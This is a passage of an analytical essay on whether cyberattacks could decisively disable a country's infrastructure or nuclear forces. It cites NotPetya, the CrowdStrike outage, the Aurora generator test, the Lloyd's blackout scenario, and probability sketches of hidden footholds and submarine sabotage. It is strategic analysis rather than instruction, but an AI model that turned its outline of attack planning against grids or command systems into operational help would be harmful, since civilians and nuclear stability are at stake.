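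Attackers have already used access gained in advance during a war, though on a small scale. In June 2025, during the war between Iran and Israel, a group linked to Iran released wipers against Israeli targets. Dragos' *Launched* describes this as the rapid activation of pre-positioned access. The wipers had no known effect on the fighting.

### Nitro Zeus and other American plans

The United States has reportedly planted intrusions in its rivals' networks too. In February 2016 The New York Times described an American plan called Nitro Zeus, revealed by the documentary film *Zero Days*. If talks over Iran's nuclear programme failed and a war began, American hackers would disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. At its height, the plan involved thousands of military and intelligence staff, who spent tens of millions of dollars and placed hidden software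 in Iranian networks in advance. A narrower plan would have used a worm against the computers at Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. Washington shelved Nitro Zeus after the nuclear agreement of 2015, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

The plan is hard to reconcile with Haugh's complaint that China's interest in basic services goes against how the American military would choose targets, since Iranian civilians use the power grid too. It also suggests that intrusions like Volt Typhoon's are not unique to China. American hackers also reportedly planted code in Russia's grid by 2019, and that code is not known to have caused a blackout.

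Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, show that it can be much easier to gain access to computers than to use that access. According to The Washington Post in 2013, one NSA programme had active implants in 68,975 machines in 2011 but made full use of only 8,448, because it did not have enough people to operate the rest. Most of these implants were presumably for spying, and an attack that wiped machines automatically would need fewer operators. But sabotaging physical equipment takes more attention per target than stealing files, so a state with access to hundreds of utilities may be able to attack only a few of them effectively on the same day.

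American planners treated Nitro Zeus as a way to open a war. Its targets were the radars, telephones and power supplies that would help Iran resist an air campaign. The Taiwan scenario is similar, except that the cyberattacks would support an invasion fleet instead of bombers. Planting intrusions in advance lets the attacker complete months of preparation before the crisis and choose when to strike, which makes cyberattacks a much better supplement to force than they were for Russia in 2022. Gartzke's objection still applies, because the attacker needs forces ready to exploit the delay.

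The exception would be Rounds's scenario, if Washington abandoned Taiwan because it feared the intrusions hidden in US power and water systems. That would be decisive against the United States in the sense of forcing an opponent to concede, but China's army would still have to cross the strait and take the island.

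## Could many systems be brought down at once and kept down?

To paralyse a country as Clarke and Panetta described, a cyberattack would have to stop many systems at once and keep them stopped for weeks or months. Past attacks have done at most one of these. Stuxnet permanently wrecked centrifuges, but only at one plant, and the attack on Kyivstar cut off half of Ukraine's population for about a week.

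The easiest way to hit many systems at once is to attack something they share. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they depend on one component or contain the same flaw. The best-known examples in computing are Russia's NotPetya attack in 2017 and the faulty update released by the American company CrowdStrike in 2024.

### NotPetya

Many Ukrainian businesses used M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by a small family firm in Kyiv. Their computers installed its updates automatically. According to Maschmeyer, by May 2017 Sandworm had found a way into the firm's update server, whose software had not been updated since 2013. The hackers tested this route with a less harmful program, which infected 134 victims. On 22 June they sent NotPetya to M.E.Doc's customers as part of an update, and activated it five days later.

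NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, but no key existed, so nobody could recover files by paying. The program spread by itself from the first infected computer in an office to the others. One Ukrainian security expert estimated, based on the companies he had helped, that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine.

NotPetya also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The White House later put the worldwide cost at about $10 billion. Maschmeyer's figure for Ukraine, 0.5 per cent of a GDP of roughly $112 billion, comes to about $560 million. Both figures are rough, but if they are close, more than nine-tenths of the cost fell outside the country Russia was attacking. Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft, was among the victims, though it said it had switched to a backup system and kept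 producing oil.

The Danish shipping company Maersk is the best-documented victim of NotPetya. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had to install 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, and did so in ten days, a job he thought would normally take six months (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding everything took five weeks. The essential systems probably came back in ten days and the rest followed.

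Maersk was also lucky. NotPetya had wiped its domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what, and without a copy the company could not easily rebuild its network. Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown* recounts that staff found one intact copy in Ghana. Wired reported that a local power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived.

While its computers were down, Maersk's staff booked and moved cargo by hand, and CIO Dive reports that volume fell by only 20 per cent. The company lost $250 million to $300 million. FedEx recovered less well, warning investors that its European subsidiary TNT might never get back all its systems and data.

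### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software monitors customers' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update containing 21 pieces of information, one more than the program was built to handle. The program tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), but many machines had already installed it.

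In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update had affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of the total. But CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights, according to TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next*.

The damage was slight, since deleting one file fixed a machine. But many computers crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand. By 24 July, CrowdStrike counted more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines online, and by 29 July about 99 per cent, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages overstate the recovery because they include customers' machines that had never crashed. Getting computers running again also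 did not end the disruption. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, largely because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up.

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, and the company says an attacker could not have exploited the bug that caused it. But an attacker who controlled its update system could have sent a wiper, and millions of machines would then have needed rebuilding, as Maersk's did. Spies have taken over a supplier's updates before, at SolarWinds. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers delay them, which should limit how far a bad one spreads unless the attacker also controls the staging.

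The outage left China largely unharmed because few organisations there use CrowdStrike. Russian companies had no such protection from NotPetya because they ran Windows, like companies elsewhere. A country whose economy runs on different software from its enemy's could release something like NotPetya with much less fear of hurting itself.

### A generator in Idaho

Staff can restore even a ruined computer network in a few weeks by reinstalling its software, and power crews can close breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine. To keep systems down longer, attackers would have to destroy machinery that takes months to repair or replace.

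In the 2007 Aurora test, the US Department of Homeland Security showed that computer commands can wreck a generator. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds, and if a breaker disconnects it and then reconnects it out of step, the shaft suffers a violent jolt. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory did this repeatedly to a 27-ton diesel generator, and within three minutes it was a smoking wreck. Waltman's *Aurora* uses released government files to show that the test took almost a year to plan and cost more than $2 million. The malicious code was 21 lines long, according to Gizmodo's *The true story of the computer worm*.

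The test generator was small. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* gives its rating as 3.8 megavolt-amperes, or less than 4 megawatts, whereas the generators in a large power station produce hundreds of megawatts each. The article also notes that the test was not done over the internet. The test proved that the method works, but an attacker would still have to get into a real power station and defeat its protection.

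Zeller (2010) concluded in *Myth or Reality* that standard protection would not stop a well-executed attack of this kind, but that many of the remedies were cheap. He worked for a company that makes protective relays, so he had an interest in both conclusions. He added that the same surges could shorten a transformer's life or make it fail. Control Global complained that very few utilities had done anything about the problem. It is hard to know how many have acted since, because utilities have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses.

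### Fifty generators

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, is the most detailed public attempt to imagine Aurora on a large scale. It was written to estimate what insurers might have to pay, and it calls the scenario improbable but technically possible.

In the scenario, hired hackers spend months studying the power industry in the north-eastern United States and then hide malware in more than 100 power-station control rooms. Protective relays make the attack unworkable in 57 per cent of those rooms. On a hot July day, when demand is high, the hackers damage 50 generators almost simultaneously. This removes about 18,000 megawatts from a region that needs 194,000 at its peak, and the rest of the grid collapses, leaving 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington, DC without power. Electricity returns to about half the area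 within three days.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% of supply returns | Lost US output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

The scenario assumes that 10 per cent of generators are still vulnerable to an Aurora attack. The region has 676 generators of 100 megawatts or more at 261 power stations. The hackers would therefore have to get into about 190 stations on average, nearly three-quarters of the total, to find 50 vulnerable generators.

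The length of the outages is also uncertain. Lloyd's drew on records of American power cuts from 2002 to 2014, the longest of which followed a wildfire and lasted 23 days. Some of these records are plainly wrong. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) lists a thunderstorm that supposedly cut off 330,000 megawatts in part of the region, far more than the whole region uses. This makes its estimates of how rarely such large losses of power occur hard to trust.

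Much of the delay in restoring power in the scenario comes from fear of losing more generators. Losing 18,000 megawatts would leave the region less than 10 per cent short at the summer peak, and engineers could share out a shortage of that size with rolling blackouts. Parts of New York stay dark for up to two weeks because companies with undamaged generators will not reconnect them until they know what destroyed the others. Such caution is plausible, since Colonial Pipeline shut down its own pipeline after criminals had encrypted only its office computers. But companies do this in peacetime, when waiting costs them less than a ruined machine, and a government at war could order them to reconnect despite the risk.

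Lloyd's itself explained why the damage would be limited. Most of the generators would be repairable. Power stations use different equipment and software, so an attack that works on one may fail on the next. The hackers would also have to strike everywhere at once, because operators would take their generators safely offline after the first two or three incidents. The hackers would have to repeat the effort in six more regions to black out the rest of the country.

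### Restarting Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel traced the blackout to a combination of causes, including unstable voltages, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected themselves, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. A cyberattack did not cause the blackout, but the recovery shows how fast engineers can restart an entire grid.

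The collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off more than 31,000 megawatts of demand, according to Digital Substation. Power Peak Digest reports that the sudden loss of just over 2,500 megawatts of generation helped to start it. An attacker may therefore not have to disable much to black out a whole country if its grid is already unstable. But grids are seldom that unstable, so the attacker would have to strike at the right moment.

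Most power stations need electricity from outside to start their own pumps and fans. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few that can start alone, many of them hydroelectric. Each one supplies a small area, called a black-start island, and the engineers add more stations and customers to it before joining the islands together. In Spain some of the first attempts failed and some lines kept tripping, but eight islands were running three hours after the collapse. Portugal restored its whole transmission grid in about 12 hours and Spain in about 16.

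Conditions for recovery were favourable because the equipment was intact, nobody was interfering with the control rooms, and France and Morocco could send power across the border. Attackers who had also wiped the control computers and sabotaged the black-start stations could probably stretch the 16 hours into days, but hardly into months while the generators, lines and transformers still worked.

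### Waiting for a transformer

Large transformers are the hardest part of a grid to replace. Each can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build most to order. American buyers waited about 50 weeks for one in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid, Power Magazine reports. Some buyers now wait up to four years, according to pv magazine USA (2026), partly because data centres are competing for the same factories.

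A country whose transformers burned out would not necessarily spend four years without power. Most of the wait for a new one is time spent in a queue, and in an emergency a government could send the next transformers off the production line to the places that needed them most. Utilities keep some spares and can move others from less important substations. In a 2012 trial, the Department of Homeland Security had specially designed emergency transformers driven from St Louis to Houston and installed within a week. But the shortage leaves fewer transformers to divert. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply would fall 30 per cent short of demand in 2025.

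No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer, though Sandworm's 2016 attack on the relays near Kyiv might have led to that if it had succeeded.

### Hiding in a hundred places

The chance of staying hidden at many sites falls with every month the attacker waits. Suppose the owner of each network has a 1 per cent chance of discovering the intruder each month, independently of the others. The chance that n footholds all survive for m months is then 0.99^(n × m). The chance that ten footholds all last a year is 0.99^120, or about 30 per cent. For a hundred footholds, it is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million.

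On average, though, 89 of the hundred footholds would still be hidden at the end of the year. Discovery of the other 11 would spoil the plan only if the victims understood what they had found and warned everyone else. The chance that no such warning goes out before the attack varies widely with the assumptions used.

| Assumption | Ten footholds | A hundred footholds |
|---|---|---|
| Every discovery leads to a warning | 30% | 0.0006% |
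| One discovery in ten leads to a warning | 89% | 30% |
| The footholds share one flaw, and defenders find all of them or none | 89% | 89% |
| Every discovery leads to a warning, but the attack comes after five days | 98% | 85% |

Victims may well ignore much of what they find, as the Ukrainian power companies did in 2015. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few companies notice strange traffic, take it for a fault, wipe the affected machines and tell nobody, partly to protect their reputations. If nine out of ten discoveries go unreported, an attacker with a hundred footholds is about as likely to be exposed as one with ten would be if victims reported every discovery.

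A shared flaw helps the attacker even more in this calculation, because the attacker has to keep only one secret. But the third row overstates this advantage, because any one of a hundred victims could notice the flaw and expose it for all of them. The Russian spies who tampered with SolarWinds' software, for example, stayed hidden for months until one victim, the security company FireEye, investigated a breach of its own network and warned the others.

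NotPetya comes closest to the last row. Sandworm sent out the update used in the attack only five days beforehand, so the victims had little time to find it. Five days is enough to wipe office computers, which are much the same everywhere, but far too short to learn how to wreck the machinery at a hundred different power stations.

### Hitting nine targets

Even if the attackers stay undetected, some of their attacks may fail. Suppose a plan requires knocking out nine particular substations on the same day, and each attack has an independent 80 per cent chance of working. The probability that all nine succeed is 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent. On average, about seven substations would be knocked out, which might still cause a serious blackout, but the planners could not count on causing the blackout they wanted.

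If all nine substations use the same software, and the attack works either on all of them or on none, the chance of complete success rises from 13 to 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent of the time, every attack fails and the attacker has started a war for no benefit. Careless defenders also improve the attacker's odds. If staff ignore alarms that would have let them intervene, and each attack's chance of success rises to 95 per cent, all nine succeed 63 per cent of the time. The attacker can also aim at more targets than it needs. If disabling any nine of twelve substations is enough, the chance of success is 79 per cent, even with independent attacks that each work 80 per cent of the time.

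Targets in real power grids can share weaknesses while running different equipment. Sandworm had to learn three makes of control software for its 2015 attack in Ukraine. In Poland, hackers got into at least 30 wind and solar farms because the sites shared the same careless habits, but they caused no blackout. Getting into many sites through a shared flaw is easier than doing serious damage at each one, because the damage depends on local equipment.

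### When damage would outlast repair

How long the harm lasts depends on how much the attackers destroy and how fast the victim can replace it. If they destroy N transformers, and the owners have S usable spares and can get R more each month, replacing them all takes (N − S)/R months. With invented figures of 60 destroyed, 20 spares and 10 new ones a month, replacement would take four months.

But the grid can supply the army, the railways and the arms factories without every transformer. To stop a country fighting, an attack would have to leave too little working equipment for even these users, and the shortage would have to last for months. The malware would have to defeat safety devices at many sites, including mechanical ones that cannot be controlled over a network. It would have to do so within minutes, before operators disconnected everything else. The losses would also have to exceed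 the spares, the transformers that could be moved from elsewhere and any that allies could send.

Attackers might also keep systems down without destroying machinery if they could break back in as fast as the victim cleaned up. They would need to have corrupted the backups or kept ways in that the defenders could not find or close. A victim can usually prevent this by disconnecting its networks and rebuilding from offline backups, if it has them and can manage for a while without the connections.

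An outage can last longer when many organisations are hit at once. Maersk recovered quickly partly because most of the world was still working, so it could buy equipment and get help from more than 130 Deloitte staff. A hundred companies of its size, all wiped on the same day, would together have needed about 13,000 such specialists and 4.5 million PCs. Manufacturers ship about that many PCs in a week, but people who can rebuild a large network are much scarcer, and those who understand the control system of a particular power station are scarcer still. Many victims would have to wait for help, and a government would have to decide whose systems to restore first.

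## Could cyberattacks disable nuclear forces?

A country that has lost its electricity, banks and telephones may still be able to launch nuclear missiles. Anyone who paralysed the United States, Russia or China through its computers would risk losing cities in return, unless the attack also disabled the victim's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) treated nuclear weapons as the ultimate American response to a catastrophic cyberattack, and so raised the question of whether they would still work after one.

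### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to learn of attacks and order the use of nuclear weapons. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) divide it into warning sensors, command centres, the weapons with their crews, and the communications that link them.

In the American system, a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and radar on the ground then tracks the missile. Officers compare the two sets of data, because a fault that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar. If the warning looks real, they bring the president into an emergency conference. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president may have only minutes to decide. If the president orders a launch, the military sends a short coded message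 to missile crews, bombers and submarines. The crews check it against codes they already hold, and at least two people have to act together to fire.

Computers help at each of these steps, so there are many places to interfere. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, sorts attacks into two kinds. Disabling attacks stop weapons, warnings or orders from getting through. Enabling attacks cause a launch or an explosion, for example by making warning computers show an attack that isn't happening. An enabling attack might suit a terrorist, but a state that wants to escape retaliation needs a disabling one.

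Futter also explains why engineers cannot just impose the tightest possible controls on nuclear weapons. Leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise, and these aims conflict. A code that stops a rogue officer from firing a missile must also reach the crew before they can carry out a real order, so an attacker who can block the code can disable the missile without tampering with it.

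### What stands in the way

Nuclear systems are almost certainly cut off from the internet. This is a serious obstacle, but Stuxnet reached isolated systems at Natanz, and in 2008 an infected USB stick carried spying software into classified American military networks. Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it arrives. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet spies altered 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad to transmit every keystroke. According to the Defense Science Board, the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped it off.

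Old equipment also gives some protection. Until 2019, the network that carried orders to American missile crews used eight-inch floppy disks, a format from the 1970s. Few hackers know such machines well, and the machines run much less software than modern ones, so they contain fewer flaws. Futter quotes a Boeing manager who worked on land-based missiles as saying that "while it's old it's very secure".

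The American military also has several independent ways to send a launch order, including landlines, satellites, ground radio stations and aircraft that trail long antennas. They use different equipment, and any one of them may be enough. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of four such channels, independently of the others, would block all four only about 66 per cent of the time.

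Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to reach. A missile submarine on patrol almost never transmits. It receives messages by very low frequency radio, which penetrates a little way into seawater. The signal is so slow that it carries only short messages, which makes it a poor route for malware. An attacker would probably have to plant the malicious code while the submarine was in port, and the code would have to stay hidden and still work months later.

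Killing the leaders, or cutting them off, might not prevent retaliation either. Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. The crew can fire without a code from London. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter. If the system detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership, officers in a bunker can launch rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him.

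American submarine crews today depend more on a message from outside, which supplies a code they need to unlock the firing key. This makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes American communications a more tempting target than British ones.

### Tests, audits and a loose circuit card

The Defense Science Board's task force found that the United States regularly checked its nuclear forces for reliability, but had never tested most of the systems end to end against the most capable attackers, those able to spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in a system. A 2007 Air Force study had examined part of the problem for land-based missiles. The task force still expected deterrence to hold, because only a few states could mount such an attack, they had a great deal to lose, and the United States would probably work out who had done it.

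The task force's finding describes a lack of knowledge about whether nuclear systems are vulnerable, but people often quote it as evidence that they are. The task force did not report that anyone had broken into nuclear command and control. General Robert Kehler, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said that he knew of no significant vulnerability but admitted that "we don't know what we don't know".

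Five years later, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed reports of Pentagon tests run between 2012 and 2017 on weapons that were mostly still in development. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third went unnoticed for weeks. When testers deliberately crashed one system, its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

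The auditors did not name the weapons, but GAO officials said in interviews that the programmes under review included the new Columbia-class missile submarine and the replacement for the Minuteman land-based missile, WRAL reported. The submarine was not necessarily the system with the nine-second password, and the developers may also have fixed many of the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the testers used fairly simple tools and usually had only days or weeks, whereas a hostile state could take years.

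Accidents provide another kind of evidence. In October 2010, an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. The cause was a loose circuit card in a computer. Officials said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. Some experts worried more that somebody might have exploited the fault to launch them without permission.

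Warning systems have also failed. In 1979, a technician loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack onto a live computer, and missile crews across the United States went on alert. A faulty component caused two more false warnings in June 1980. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's rule that if something can happen by accident, somebody could often cause it on purpose. The rule helps identify weak points, but it is little help in judging how easy they are to attack. To repeat the Wyoming fault, an attacker would have to reach the right computer, remain hidden and produce the fault at a chosen moment, at every missile base at once. Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of gaining remote access to such systems and controlling them covertly "cannot be overstated".

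Modernisation will change these odds because new missiles, submarines and command networks contain far more software than the ones they replace, and more of that software resembles what hackers already know. Another Defense Science Board task force advised that new nuclear weapons should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. For its missile submarines, Britain's navy chose a version of Windows that critics in the software industry thought less secure than the alternatives. Some of the old American equipment remains in use for now because of delays. GAO has reported that Sentinel, the Minuteman's replacement, has exceeded its legal limits on cost and schedule and that the Air Force is replanning it.

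### Sabotage before launch

The best-known reported attempt to stop nuclear missiles by hacking is an American campaign against North Korea. Missile defence specialists call such efforts "left of launch" because they come before launch on a timeline read from left to right. Sabotage might keep a missile from leaving the ground or make it break up on the way, so that no interceptor would have to hit its warhead in flight.

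The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. The newspaper said that the Musudan, a medium-range missile, had failed in 88 per cent of its flight tests. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016, and seven of the tests failed.

Nobody has shown publicly that hackers caused these failures. The Musudan used a difficult engine adapted from an old Soviet submarine missile, and North Korea was testing it in a hurry. In September 2016, midway through the Musudan tests, three missiles of an older design flew about 1,000 kilometres without trouble. Saboteurs could have targeted only the Musudan, but bad engineering explains the same pattern.

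The setback did not last, whatever its cause. North Korea switched to a different engine and launched its first intercontinental missile in July 2017. If the United States did sabotage the Musudan, the failures may have persuaded the engineers to abandon the design that American hackers knew how to break.

Ruining missile tests is also much easier than disarming a country. A saboteur succeeds by spoiling a few launches a year, even if others go well. Sabotage meant to prevent retaliation would have to stay dormant through years of tests and maintenance and then stop every missile on the same day.

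The same objection applies to older reports. Futter describes a CIA operation in the 1980s that fed the Soviet Union defective computer chips and altered software, some of which ended up in military equipment. A former senior official told him that Western governments could have compromised many Soviet strategic systems if ordered to, but the order never came, so no one knows whether they could have.

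Attacks on sensors have a slightly better record. In 2007, Israel allegedly used a cyberattack to interfere with Syrian air defence radar while its jets bombed a suspected nuclear site. A first strike on a nuclear power would be harder than a raid by a few aircraft, which only requires confusing one radar network for one night. The attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor, and the target's submarines could retaliate even if the deception worked.

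### An advantage that nobody can reveal

Gartzke and Lindsay are generally sceptical about cyberwar, but they make an exception for attacks on nuclear command and control. They fear that such attacks could help start a war, though they do not expect them to win one easily.

Gartzke and Lindsay begin by noting that nuclear weapons are unusual because a country can show them off without weakening them. The Soviet Union drove missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its submarine bases. Knowing about the missiles did not help the United States stop them, so both sides could see how terrible a war would be and had good reason to compromise. But a country that reveals that it has hacked an enemy's systems helps the enemy shut it out. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

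An example with invented numbers shows how a secret cyberattack could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Suppose a strong state will back down unless it thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 20 per cent. At first both sides put the chance at 90 per cent, so the strong state will back down, and its weaker opponent knows this. Then the strong state secretly breaks into the opponent's command system and lowers its own estimate to 10 per cent. It no longer intends to back down, but the opponent still puts the chance at 90 per cent and expects the strong state to give way, so neither side does. The strong state could end the misunderstanding by revealing what it has done, but the opponent would then repair the system and the chance would return to 90 per cent.

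The outcome of such a crisis depends on whether the victim notices an intrusion and can fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay also allow for false alarms, in which the victim believes it has found an intrusion that does not exist.

| What the victim knows | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| Detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | The rival can bluff, or the victim may fire while it still can | The attacker can demand concessions, or the victim may fire while it still can |
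| Detects an intrusion and repairs it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

A cyberattack on nuclear forces would come closest to deciding a conflict if the attacker could use it to demand concessions. A government that learned in mid-crisis that its missiles would not fire, and that it could not repair them in time, might well give in. But Gartzke and Lindsay expect the opportunity to be brief. Once the victim had restored its forces, it could go back on whatever it had agreed to. The attacker would also need visible military forces to exploit the opportunity.

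They think the danger is greatest between unequal opponents, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side has the skill to break into the other's systems and a strong motive to limit the damage if war comes, while the weaker side may not notice the intrusion and may risk war believing that its weapons still work. Two capable states are more likely to detect each other's intrusions, or to hold back for fear of discovery.

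The idea of disabling nuclear forces by attacking their communications is older than the internet. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a NATO source, about an American programme called CANOPY WING. It included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to aircraft and submarines in computer-simulated voices. It also included precision weapons to destroy command bunkers. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have planned to disable the communications without also destroying the missiles, because the Soviet Union would have restored its communications and prepared to fire.

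Nobody has observed the behaviour their theory predicts in a real crisis, but researchers have tested the theory in war games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) describes a game in which 580 players handled a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had a cyber exploit against the other side's nuclear command and control, and some knew that their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push players into firing first. Teams with the exploit tended to be overconfident and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams that knew they were vulnerable were more inclined to delegate or automate launch authority.

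These results support Gartzke and Lindsay's argument about the attacker's overconfidence. They give less support to the common fear that a government will fire its missiles as soon as it suspects it has been hacked. Players in a game do not face real annihilation, so neither result is certain to hold for presidents. Gartzke and Lindsay think hacking only slightly raises the tiny risk of nuclear war, but they consider even that increase important because so many people would die.

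### Ten submarines

Suppose an attacker has managed to place malicious code aboard ten missile submarines at sea, and the code has a 95 per cent chance of preventing a launch on each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of disabling all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one submarine can still fire. An American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads, enough to destroy many cities.

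To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent on each. Few weapons are that reliable, and no one has used this one before. Even then, the United States would still have bombers and 400 land-based missiles.

Submarines of one class run much the same software, so a shared flaw could cause a common-mode failure. If the malicious code stops either all ten submarines or none, the chance of stopping all ten is 95 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if each submarine fails independently. In the other 5 per cent of cases, all ten can fire, with about 900 warheads between them. An average of half a submarine survives in both scenarios, but the shared flaw makes retaliation less likely and much more destructive if it happens.

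The submarines also share the communications that carry their orders. An attacker who blocked every channel would not need to attack the submarines themselves, which is a stronger objection to the arithmetic than shared software. That objection applies mainly to crews that cannot fire without a message. A British commander who received no messages might open the prime minister's letter of instructions.

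Britain is also more exposed because it usually has only one missile submarine on patrol. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of disabling that submarine would have the same chance of disabling the whole force at sea. Small nuclear powers therefore have more to fear from hackers than large ones, though Britain could count on the United States as an ally.

An attacker would struggle to find out whether its code worked. Submarines on patrol do not report their condition, and a test on a real one might alert the crew. The attacker could build a replica, as Stuxnet's makers did, but would need about 300 successful trials in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the attack fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Even then, the code might fail on the real submarines, because their software might have changed since or the crew might have a manual procedure that the attacker's spies had missed.

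The victim's crews would also have time to make repairs. Submarines can stay at sea for months, and a crew might fix a broken launch computer in hours or days. To prevent retaliation permanently, the attacker would have to find and sink the submarines before the repairs were finished. So even a very successful cyberattack on nuclear forces would probably be the opening of a military strike, and could be decisive only with the weapons that followed.

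A leader might still gamble on a cyberattack if war seemed certain anyway, because a 60 per cent chance of stopping missiles that are about to arrive is far better than none. States therefore have reason to develop such attacks, and their opponents have reason to worry, even though the ability to launch one is a very poor reason to start a war.

### Would AI make retaliation impossible?

Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy second-strike capability, but most agree on what is at stake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear retaliation. They add that if Russia or China believed an American project was about to achieve this, that country would have a strong motive to attack the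 project first.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list weapons that such an AI might produce. One is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, much like the cyber Pearl Harbor imagined in the 1990s. They class it as "subnuclear" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The inventions they think might end deterrence are mostly other technologies: sensors that detect submerged submarines, systems that locate mobile missile launchers, and defences that shoot down whatever the victim fires. They also mention elaborate AI deceptions that could confuse leaders about what is happening. These might involve hacking, but they would not disarm the country.

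Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment are more confident in nuclear forces. They argued this in a Foreign Affairs article and an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025. According to a summary by their interviewer, Rodriguez, they think AI cannot give any country total dominance as long as its rivals keep a secure second strike. An AI lead might make a country much richer and its army much stronger, but the country still could not attack a rival that could destroy its cities.

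Submarines will probably remain hard to find because light and most radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, and the oceans are enormous and noisy. A navy that thinks its submarines are being tracked can also build quieter boats or use decoys. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because missing even one would ruin the plan, just as it would for a hacker trying to disable them.

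Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost. He says such a strike must prevent a launch on warning, find and sink the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. He argues that none of these tasks is physically impossible, but that doing them all has been far too expensive.

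Pimpale's argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If the leading country's interceptors then cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading country can afford to build more interceptors than the rival can build missiles. It could also afford thousands of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

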